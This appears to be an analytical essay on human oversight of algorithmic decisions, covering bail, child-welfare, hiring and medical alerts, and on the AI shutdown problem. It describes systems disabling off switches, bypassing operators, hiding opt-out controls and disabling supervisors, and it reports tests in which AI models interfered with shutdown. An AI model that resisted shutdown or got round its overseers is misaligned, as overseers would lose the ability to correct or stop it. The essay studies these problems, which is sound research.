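Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong. An overseer reviews them all and corrects 14 of the 20 errors, but she also wrongly reverses 5% of the 980 correct decisions, or 49 of them. The 6 errors she missed and the 49 she introduced add up to 55, nearly three times as many as the system made alone.

The overseer's overrides reduce the number of errors only if she reverses fewer than 14 of the 980 correct decisions, or about 1.4%. In general, let *e* be the share of cases the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors the overseer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions she reverses. Overrides reduce errors if *w* is less than *ce*/(1 − *e*).

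The limit depends heavily on how accurate the system is. If it were wrong in 20% of cases, the same overseer could reverse up to 17.5% of its correct decisions before she did more harm than good. With an error rate of 0.2%, the limit would be only 0.14%. An overseer who was valuable when an organisation first installed a poor system can therefore become a liability after several upgrades, even if she works the same way as before.

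The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but some are often worse than others. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful reversal, her 14 corrections prevent more harm than her 49 mistakes cause, and she could wrongly reverse up to about 14% of the correct decisions without doing more harm than good. This might describe a radiologist who checks scans for bleeding, since an unnecessary second look does much less harm than an untreated haemorrhage.

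### Child-welfare calls and a faulty score

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline staff software that calculates a risk score. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. The software estimates how likely it is that the authorities will remove each child from home and how likely it is that somebody will report the child again. It shows the worker the highest result as a number from 1 to 20. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

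The county later discovered that database queries sometimes returned zeros in place of a family's real records, so the screen showed the wrong score. Deliberately showing workers wrong scores would have been unethical, but the fault let De-Arteaga and her co-authors compare the score workers saw with the score they should have seen across 11,802 reports.

When a case showed a score between 11 and 15, workers sent it for investigation almost 60% of the time if the fault had made the score too low, and about 30% of the time otherwise. The investigators' later decisions support the workers' choices. Investigators opened a case for services for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, but for only 15% of the rest.

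Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory" and 57% of those that the fault had mislabelled that way. They closed the other 43% of the mislabelled cases, although each closure needed a supervisor's approval.

The study shows that experienced staff didn't follow the score blindly and that they departed from it more often when it was wrong. Its figures don't give an error count like the one in the invented example. The study treats the tool's intended score as correct, but that score can also be wrong about a family, and risk is only one of the things a worker has to consider. Investigators' findings exist only for the families they visited.

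De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest reasons for this. Workers heard the call themselves and could look up the family's correct records elsewhere in the system. They had also done the job for years without a score. Workers hired after 2016 might never have learned to read the raw records, so the result may not last.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home or to jail while awaiting trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the US mid-Atlantic region, from October 2016 to March 2020. A risk score produced a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of those to detain, and 18% of all recommendations.

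By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning failure to appear in court or another arrest, which makes it possible to measure whether an override was wise. But a judge may also override because she wants to release more people than the score's designers did, which is a policy difference rather than a mistake. So the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80 with the lowest scores.

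Some of those 80 would be people she had detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so defendants with the same score were similar, on average, across judges. Lenient judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants. The researchers used the records of judges with different release rates to estimate how a whole group would have behaved if everyone in it had been released.

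The judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better and weaker judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so no one could have told the two groups apart by their override rates. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

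The weaker judges also became stricter with other defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), an NBER summary of the research, shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points within two work periods. The better judges showed no such fall.

Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges were good far more reliably than which ones, because many judges had too few cases. That makes it hard for the city to let only the best judges override. "Misconduct" is also an imperfect measure, since an arrest isn't proof of a crime and someone may miss a hearing because they missed a bus. But the results were similar under several narrower definitions and one that weighed the social cost of each kind of misconduct.

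The hotline and courtroom cases seem to support opposite conclusions, but the Allegheny score was faulty, while the bail score was working as designed. An overseer is most useful when the system breaks, and whether that benefit outweighs the harm from her everyday mistakes depends on how often it breaks.

In the invented example, the overseer added 35 errors per 1,000 cases. Suppose a fault raises the system's errors from 20 to 200 per 1,000. She now corrects 140 of them and wrongly reverses 40 of the 800 correct decisions, preventing a net 100 errors. Her overrides would reduce total errors only if the fault affected more than a quarter of all cases. An organisation with a reliable system would do better to look for faults directly, for example by comparing live scores with recalculated ones, and to let staff override freely once it suspects a fault.

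### Overseers and biased advice

Lawmakers often expect human overseers to stop an AI system from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this on 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, either for a job or for a loan, and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. One group had no AI. A second had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

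The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one, which discriminated. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. The fair system did not remove their bias over nationality, and the generic one led them to discriminate against Italians.

Yet participants didn't follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Most would have earned more by always accepting the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

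People didn't reject the advice they should have rejected, and this matters more than how often they overrode the system. A system that only weakly influences each choice can still skew the overall results, because it pushes in the same direction every time while people's reasons for disagreeing vary. Banks and employers may find this hard to detect, since all their staff can truthfully say that they often overrule the computer.

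People followed biased advice more closely in a University of Washington experiment reported in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The 528 participants, all in the United States, screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations, and their choices mirrored the AI's racial bias even when that bias was moderate. The human check didn't remove the discrimination in either experiment, but the two differ in task, country and type of bias, so they don't settle how far people usually follow such advice.

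Thirteen of the European participants later took part in interviews and workshops. They generally saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Most workplaces could provide that more easily than they could change people's preferences.

### Medical alerts that nobody reads

Hospital software warns doctors about drugs that are dangerous together, and in many hospitals doctors dismiss most of these warnings. A 2020 review by Poly and colleagues found override rates between 46% and 96% across studies. The share of those overrides that expert reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. A doctor may be right to dismiss a warning if the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, or if the doctor has already ordered the blood test it recommends.

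Suppose a doctor gets 100 alerts a day and five of them matter. If she spends 20 seconds on each, that takes 33 minutes a day. If she dismisses them all unread, she is right 95% of the time, and being right so often will encourage her to keep doing it.

A hard stop removes that choice, because the user can't dismiss it or can lift it only through another person. In 2010, Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of software with a near-hard stop, meant to keep doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding. The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to either the near-hard stop or a comparison group without it.

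The block changed what clinicians prescribed. They did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of alerts in the group with the block, compared with 14% in the comparison group. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients who needed immediate treatment got it late, two of them waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

The 111 avoided prescriptions don't necessarily outweigh the four delays. The trial mainly measured what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled, and most patients who take both drugs for a short time don't have a serious bleed. The delays harmed identifiable people who needed the drug. The software couldn't recognise these patients, and it had blocked the clinicians who could.

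A hard stop therefore suits orders that are almost never justified, such as a tenfold overdose of a drug that has no use at that dose. Where exceptions are common, a doctor needs to be able to override the alert within seconds, and the hospital can review her reasons afterwards. The hospital can also switch off alerts that doctors nearly always dismiss for good reasons. This may improve safety more than a louder warning would, because it gives doctors time to read the alerts that matter.

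### Should the law rely on overseers?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that provide for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies ask of them. He also argues that by assuming people can, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the overseers for the harm.

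He proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that its overseers can do their job. The public would then be able to review that justification before the agency adopts the system.

The bail study and the European experiment support Green's first objection. Allegheny is the best evidence against applying that objection to every case, although even there workers caught fewer than half of the wrongly imposed "mandatory" labels.

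Gaube and colleagues answer this kind of criticism with a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They concede much of it, including that overseers can miss errors and introduce their own biases, and they cite Green for the point that oversight may not be humanly possible in some situations. But they treat these as failures of design, and argue that results depend on the overseer's skills, the technology and the organisation together.

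They also distinguish three standards of success, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the human takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the human spots inadequate output and decides whether to override it. Synergy requires the human to override wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone often enough that the two together do better than either alone. The Allegheny workers achieved some error detection. Most of the bail judges failed at synergy. The arithmetic above is in effect a test of synergy, because it counts wrongful reversals as well as missed errors.

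This helps legislators, because a law that requires "human oversight" could mean any of the three. A standby driver who can take over has to meet a different standard from a judge whom the law expects to improve on a score. The framework offers a definition, a template for documenting who oversees what, and a list of open research questions. But a completed template shows only that a hospital has assigned the work, not that its radiologists catch errors, so Green's demand for evidence still stands. The two proposals are compatible, because an agency could use the template to state what its overseers should achieve and then test whether they achieve it.

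### What might help

Having people review fewer cases may leave fewer errors, provided they review the right ones. Suppose the software could flag 50 of its 1,000 decisions as doubtful, and those 50 included ten of its 20 errors. An overseer who corrects 70% of the errors she reviews and wrongly reverses 5% of the correct decisions would fix seven errors and add two, leaving 15 in all. If she reviewed all 1,000 decisions, 55 errors would remain.

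*When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) goes further, proposing to withhold the AI's output in cases the AI handles badly, so that the person decides without it. In milder versions, the user sees a warning about the system's uncertainty or a reminder of the organisation's policy. The paper doesn't test this strategy, which works only if the system can detect when it is likely to be wrong. The Allegheny tool probably wouldn't have met this condition, since a family with zeros in its record looks like an ordinary low-risk family.

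Another remedy is to make people form a judgement before they see the score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave people AI suggestions for making meals lower in carbohydrates, some of them wrong. Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it than when they were shown it with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an employer who lets staff choose the design will probably lose the benefit. Deciding first also takes longer, and it could make people cling to their own view when the system is right, which might lead a weak bail judge to make more bad overrides.

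In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied the opposite problem, people who refuse to use a forecast that is better than their own. Participants were considerably more willing to rely on an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the experimenters severely restricted the adjustments, and they forecast better as a result. Allowing only small adjustments gives people some control while limiting the damage when they are wrong.

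Limiting the size of adjustments also limits their benefit. Some Allegheny scores were more than 12 points too low on a 20-point scale, and a worker who could move the score by only two points could not have corrected them. An organisation could allow small adjustments without explanation and allow a full override when the user can point to something specific, such as a record the software missed, which should take only a sentence to explain.

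Practice helps people notice faults. In a small laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 24 people ran a simulated plant with a computer that diagnosed malfunctions. Those who had seen the computer fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. A drill can also teach people to act. The City of Cambridge asks escalator riders to look for the stop buttons at the top and bottom as they approach, a drill that takes a few seconds. A hospital or benefits office could have each employee halt a test copy of its system once or twice a year, so that nobody has to do it for the first time in an emergency.

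Holding overseers accountable has mixed results. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which it reduced automation bias. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before a vote, bail judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct hardly changed, so public pressure made the judges follow the algorithm more often without making their decisions more accurate.

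EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Experience is a poor substitute for this data. A judge may hear about it when someone she released commits a violent crime, but she never learns that someone she jailed would have stayed out of trouble and returned for trial. If she learns only from the cases she hears about, she will tend to become stricter. The court could correct this by showing her how defendants with similar scores behaved when her colleagues released them.

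## Will a learning system accept being overridden?

A bail judge can overrule a risk score without resistance because the score is only a number on her screen. But if a system chooses its own actions to reach a goal, and a stop would keep it from that goal, its best-scoring actions may include some that make a stop less likely. Engineers can put controls outside such a system, where it is less likely to affect them. Researchers have also tried to design systems that have no incentive to interfere. Perez, who reviewed roughly 130 sources, finds real progress on this problem but no robust solution.

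### You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead

The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains the problem with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose a robot scores one point for delivering a cup of coffee, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 points if it leaves the switch alone and a full point if it first disables the switch. Disabling the switch therefore scores higher even if nobody has programmed the robot to fear death.

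However, the robot's score counts only coffee. If the robot lost 0.2 points for disabling the switch, it would leave the switch alone. Thorstad (2026) makes this objection to the general argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A system may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and an action that serves one may set back the others.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form. They argued that, for most of the goals a system could have, it does better by keeping its options open, and a shutdown removes them all. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that what holds for most possible goals tells us little about how a particular system will behave, because developers don't pick goals at random.

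Training might still leave the goal partly to chance. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar point out that many different goals fit the same training data, because they differ only in situations that never came up. If all of these goals are equally likely, most of them favour carrying on in a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on. Thorstad finds it implausible that they are equally likely. He writes that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered an albino snake.

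These replies make resistance less certain but don't rule it out, and some AI models tested in 2025 and 2026 did interfere with shutdown. Such tests don't show how often models would do so in ordinary use. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), for example, inserted six differently worded requests into recorded sessions from three collections of software tasks. People also use AI for many other kinds of work, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

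### A machine that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine whose only aim is to do what is valuable to a human, but which doesn't know exactly what that is. The machine has a plan. It can act on the plan without asking, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the plan and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

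Suppose the machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

| Choice | If the plan is good (60%) | If the plan is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time | +8 | −2 | 4 |

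The machine does better by deferring because the human's decision carries information that the machine lacks. A human who makes no mistakes presses the switch only when the plan is bad, and stopping then serves the machine's own aim better than continuing.

If the human errs with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*. This is better than acting without asking only if *e* is below 0.4.

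When the possible gain and loss are equal, the machine does better by deferring to a human only if the human is wrong less often than the plan. If the machine estimated a 99% chance that its plan was good, it would defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Few overseers are that accurate, and most of the bail judges did worse than the score they were overruling.

A machine that is certain of its plan gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human, and loses by deferring to anyone else. Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and consider it irresponsible to show the child an off switch. But a machine that is certain and wrong also has no reason to obey in the game, because it would attribute even a justified stop to human error.

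The fixed error rate is a simplification. In the paper's model, the human makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. She allows a plan worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a less reliable human. With *β* at 5, she is wrong about 45% of the time when the stakes are 1 and about 12% of the time when they are 10. That is plausible for someone with time to think, but the Lion Air pilots had very little time, and having their lives at stake did not make them more accurate.

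Designers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible, because that would make it less useful. A payment agent with no idea which invoices its firm wants to pay would have to ask the clerk about all forty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss is greater when the machine has more actions to choose from. Waiting for an answer can also cancel the benefit of asking. In the example, deferring to a perfect human gains four points over acting, so asking isn't worthwhile if the delay loses more than four.

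The game also assumes that the machine can learn what the human wants only from whether she presses the switch. If the machine had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### When the human sees less than the machine

In the basic game, the human knows what the plan is worth to her. But suppose a chemical plant's control system proposes to dump a batch. Dumping would be a waste nine times out of ten given the readings the operator can see, so she would refuse. The system also has a reading she can't see, which shows that this case is an exception and dumping is worth +10. The result is 0 if the system defers, because she blocks the plan, and +10 if it acts without asking.

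The system does better by bypassing the operator, even though it shares her goals exactly and she has made no mistake with the information she has. Putting the reading on her screen helps here, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving either side more information can make the system more or less likely to defer. A reading that settles the question for the system removes its reason to consult her, but one that reveals an unusual case may give it a reason to do so.

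The paper also notes that the payoffs in such a game may not capture everything the human cares about. The operator may want the batch handled correctly and also want to make the decision. If the system correctly dumps the batch without asking, a score that counts only the batch will be perfect, even though the operator had no say.

### Learning without the interruptions

The off-switch game concerns a single decision. A system that keeps learning while people interrupt it poses another problem, because it also learns from the interruptions.

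Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 for a round of outdoor work and 6 for a round of indoor work. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward for that round. If the robot includes these interrupted rounds in its average, it values outdoor work at 5, which is less than 6, and stays indoors. By shutting the robot down to keep it dry, its owner has unintentionally taught it to avoid the more important job.

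Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the value of what comes next. They differ in what they count as coming next:

- Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, whether or not the robot takes it.
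- Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as an action that the human forces on the robot, rather than as an event like a puncture. When the robot goes out and its owner forces it to stop, Q-learning still values going out by the best available next action, which is carrying a box for a reward of 10. Sarsa counts the forced stop, so its estimate settles at 5. A small change to Sarsa corrects this by replacing the forced action in its calculation with one the robot would have chosen itself.

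One condition of the proof is that the robot must keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if people always interrupt it in the same place. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot sometimes carry on after someone presses the button, less and less often as it learns. On one schedule that meets their conditions, a press takes effect about 86% of the time after a thousand steps and 93% after a million. An emergency stop that works this way wouldn't meet ISO's standard for factory machinery, so the method suits simulators, or interruptions that can safely fail.

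The result is quite general under those conditions. Orseau and Armstrong extend it to an idealised learner that no real computer could run, but which eventually acts well in every environment a deterministic program could produce. They present this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent system must resist being shut down. They don't know whether every learning method can have the property, and they name policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly, as an open case. This matters in practice because developers often train language models with policy search methods.

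The problem is harder when several robots learn together. If warehouse workers keep stopping one robot in a doorway, the others may learn to avoid the door even though nobody has interrupted them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses how interruptions can change what the whole group learns.

A safely interruptible robot behaves as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it keeps going out in the rain and someone has to fetch it each time. It also learns nothing from being stopped, whereas the machine in the off-switch game treats a stop as evidence that its plan was bad. The right response depends on why the person pressed the button. Rain doesn't affect how useful the boxes are, but if the owner stops the robot because it is crushing them, the robot should learn from that. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers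 have already rewarded the right things.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also leaves scheduled stops for future work. If a robot's owner switches it off at two every morning, the robot should first finish delivering whatever it is carrying, but a system that learns as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to do so.

### A recommender that loses points for opt-outs

The warehouse problem also arises in a video feed. Suppose the system scores one point for each minute watched and can show one of two kinds of video. The first kind irritates half the viewers so much that they switch to the chronological feed at once, and the other half watch for ten minutes, so the average is five. The second kind keeps everyone for six minutes.

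A learner that counts the opt-outs will choose the second kind of video, which viewers would probably prefer. The "bias" is useful here because people are objecting to the videos themselves. A safely interruptible learner would value the first kind at ten, as if nobody ever left, and would keep showing it even though half the audience leaves.

Now suppose the company adds a penalty of 20 points for each opt-out. The average for the irritating videos falls to −5, below the 6 for the videos that people like. But if the system can also change how prominently the app displays the opt-out control, it can show the irritating videos and make the control so hard to find that only 10% of viewers find it. The average is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7 points, which is higher than the average for the videos that people like.

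Deleting the sessions in which people opted out wouldn't help, because the system would then learn only from viewers who put up with the feed. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted sessions from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. A better approach is to keep the opt-out control in a fixed position that the system can't change, as the Dutch court in effect required of Meta for other reasons. The system can then reduce opt-outs mainly by choosing better videos.

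### Compensation for being stopped

Another approach, called utility indifference, takes the system's goal as fixed and offsets what the system would lose by stopping. Stuart Armstrong proposed giving a learner "compensatory rewards" for an interruption, and Nate Soares and colleagues used the idea in 2015 to make a system indifferent to a later change in its goals. If finishing the job is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0, the designers add 10 to the value of shutting down, so the system has nothing to gain by protecting itself.

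The amount has to be exactly 10. At 9, the system still gains by preventing a shutdown, and at 11 it gains by causing one. Even at 10, it has no reason to keep the switch working. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group could achieve was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such a robot might cut the switch's cable because the cable was slightly in its way.

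Indifference falls well short of what Soares and colleagues wanted. Their ideal system tolerates or assists attempts to correct it, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair its safety measures when they break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. Indifference on its own gives a system no reason to do any of the last three.

### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked whether the problem comes from a particular choice of goal or from having preferences at all. In his model, a system can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the system leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. If carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down 9, leaving the button alone is worth 9.5 on average and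 prevention 9.9. The system would therefore choose prevention over leaving the button alone, even though the two outcomes differ by only one point, provided that the effort of prevention takes away less than the 0.4 it gains.

Thornley's first theorem generalises this. A system that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, summarise a second result, which is that a system discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other. For example, a system that can tell a good delivery route from a slightly better one will rarely find running and shutting down exactly equal.

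The first theorem rests on six assumptions. Five are fairly standard in decision theory, for example that a system preferring X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Thorstad disputes the sixth, which is that the system cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

He compares this with his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, so the value of carrying on might fall from 10 to 5, below the value of 9 for shutting down. The request also makes interfering with the shutdown disobedient, which a system that respects people's wishes would count as a reason not to interfere.

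This is a good reply for a system that already gives weight to human wishes, but it offers little reassurance about one that doesn't, or one so sure of its plan that a request hardly changes its estimate. The off-switch game showed how a system can become that sure. Thorstad answers that anyone who expects either kind of system to cause a catastrophe needs to argue why developers would end up with it.

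Thornley's own proposal is to leave gaps in the system's preferences. The system would have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. A robot would prefer sorting 50 boxes in a one-hour run to sorting 40 in a one-hour run, but it would have no preference between a one-hour run and a two-hour run.

Having no preference differs from being indifferent. If someone is indifferent between tea and coffee, adding a biscuit to the tea will make her choose tea. If she can't rank a career in music against one in medicine, a slightly higher salary in medicine probably won't decide it for her. Likewise, a small gain shouldn't make Thornley's robot prefer the longer run, though it would for a robot whose designers had merely compensated it for stopping.

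In 2026, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained simple learners in small grid worlds, where a learner collects coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The training rewarded learners for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for choosing each game length equally often. The learners came close to the best possible result on both measures.

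Thorstad objects to how much reward the scheme gives up. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game a hundred. An ordinary learner presses the button and collects a hundred. A learner trained on Cullen's scheme presses it half the time and averages 50.5. It still counts as perfectly "useful" because the measure compares results only between games of the same length. Outside a grid world, a delivery robot with no preference about how long it runs might have no reason to recharge its battery. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss may be worth accepting for a system that could do great damage, but it looks too large for most robots.

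### Absolute priority for the stop command

Perhaps the simplest idea is to give the system a bonus for obeying. Benavoli and colleagues show why any fixed bonus can fail. If obeying a stop command is worth 100 and each remaining task is worth 10, the system will stop with nine tasks left but carry on with eleven, because finishing them is worth 110.

The same difficulty appears in a simulation in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), where a learner, the "child", can disable the supervisor who interrupts it, the "mother". According to the paper's calculations, the child does better by disabling her unless its reward for serving her request is at least 82% of what it earns for itself. A child that earns 6 would need about 4.9, and one that earns 600 would need 490. A reward that is large enough now may therefore be too small once the system can earn more for itself.

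An infinite bonus doesn't solve this either, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 5, so the system could no longer distinguish good work from poor work. Benavoli and colleagues instead compare options in two stages. The system first checks which options obey the command, then compares the value of the work only among those, so no number of tasks can outweigh a stop.

A learning system has to take into account whether a human has asked it to shut down. If its training examples don't record this, it may come to treat shutting down as good in general and try to bring it about, or as bad in general and resist it, depending on which was more common in the examples.

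Rules with absolute priority lead to strange behavior when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot with an absolute rule against killing, which might refuse to drive out for coffee because every car journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a stop command largely avoids this problem because it is clear and its consequences are easier to predict. That seems right once the command has arrived. But if the rule also covered the chance of missing a future command, the robot might keep testing its radio instead of working, because even the smallest improvement in reception would take priority over any useful task.

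The system also needs a way to verify who issued a shutdown command. Biyani and colleagues hid a shutdown request in files that models were reading for a task and gave them no way to check its source. One model stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Giving shutdown commands absolute priority would make such forgeries more effective, so commands with that priority need a reliable check, such as a digital signature.

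Benavoli and colleagues rely on people and equipment outside the system to reach a safe state, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. But qualified pilots can fail to do this, as the crew of the Air France A330 did. The paper also doesn't explain how to build the two-stage comparison into a real learning system. This is a large gap, because nobody writes down a language model's preferences as a list.

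A system could meet this standard perfectly and still do harm until somebody stops it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which also ranks a system's goals in strict order, shows that accepting human control and benefiting people are logically independent, so a beneficial system might ignore the switch. Obeying a command also doesn't guarantee that everything stops. *Human Control* (2023) separates the system's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which must include any subagents. This distinction is needed for cases like the payment agent's second copy.

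### A machine that tries to switch itself off

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes making shutdown the system's main goal. The system does useful work only when it can't get itself shut down. The designers make shutdown too hard for a system of ordinary ability to achieve but easy for a dangerous one, so a system that becomes dangerous should get itself shut down.

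In his design, the system runs inside two nested sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has an off button just beyond it. Each ability that would worry the designers has to give the system a way out of the inner sandbox. For example, if they worry that the system might gain unrestricted access to the web, they set up a web page that shuts the system down when anyone visits it, and they tell the system about the page. A system that gained such access would go straight to the page and have no reason to use the access for anything else.

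Conitzer gives an informal proof that this would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous system, mainly to show how many assumptions the proof requires. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level that is enough to reach the button. Developers must build and test a system between those two levels before they build the dangerous one. That system must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop making stronger systems.

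Each of these can fail. Designers may overlook a dangerous ability and provide no exit for it. A new model may go from harmless to dangerous with no intermediate stage. A system trained to complete every task it receives might delay its shutdown until it finishes, making large changes to the world in the meantime. Conitzer also worries that a system could work well for years, until people can't do without it, and then reach the button.

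An older objection is that such a system would be useless. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes agents that seek shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful, since they shut down instead of working. Conitzer's second goal is meant to address this, though a system might still spend much of its time looking for an exit. He suggests exits that a system either finds at once or never finds, so that it soon does better by working than by searching. This would also reduce the risk of a sudden shutdown years later.

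The last condition depends on the developers rather than the machine. Suppose a company has spent heavily on a new model, and the model switches itself off on its first day. The shutdown mechanism has worked as intended, and the shutdown is a sign that the model may be dangerous. The company could investigate, or it could slightly strengthen the inner wall that keeps the model from the button and try again. If it keeps strengthening the wall instead of investigating, it will eventually have a model that can't reach the button but can do serious damage.

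## Who may order a stop, and who can challenge it?

A company whose new model has just shut itself down has a commercial reason to try again, so someone outside the company may need the power to order a stop. The company needs a way to contest an order it thinks is wrong. In the summer of 2026, the US government cut off users' access to two AI models and a private firm blocked an attack by another company's agents, both without relying on a law written for stopping AI.

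Perez, a law professor, breaks the problem down into four questions:

- What can be stopped, how fast, and with what side effects?
- Who may stop it, and over whose objection?
- What evidence is enough?
- Whose knowledge counts in the decision?

Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, and a trapped person is enough evidence to justify it. With a large AI model, people can dispute who may order a stop, what evidence justifies it, and who can challenge it.

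### Two models withdrawn in June

On 9 June 2026, the US company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use. In Fable, additional software called classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

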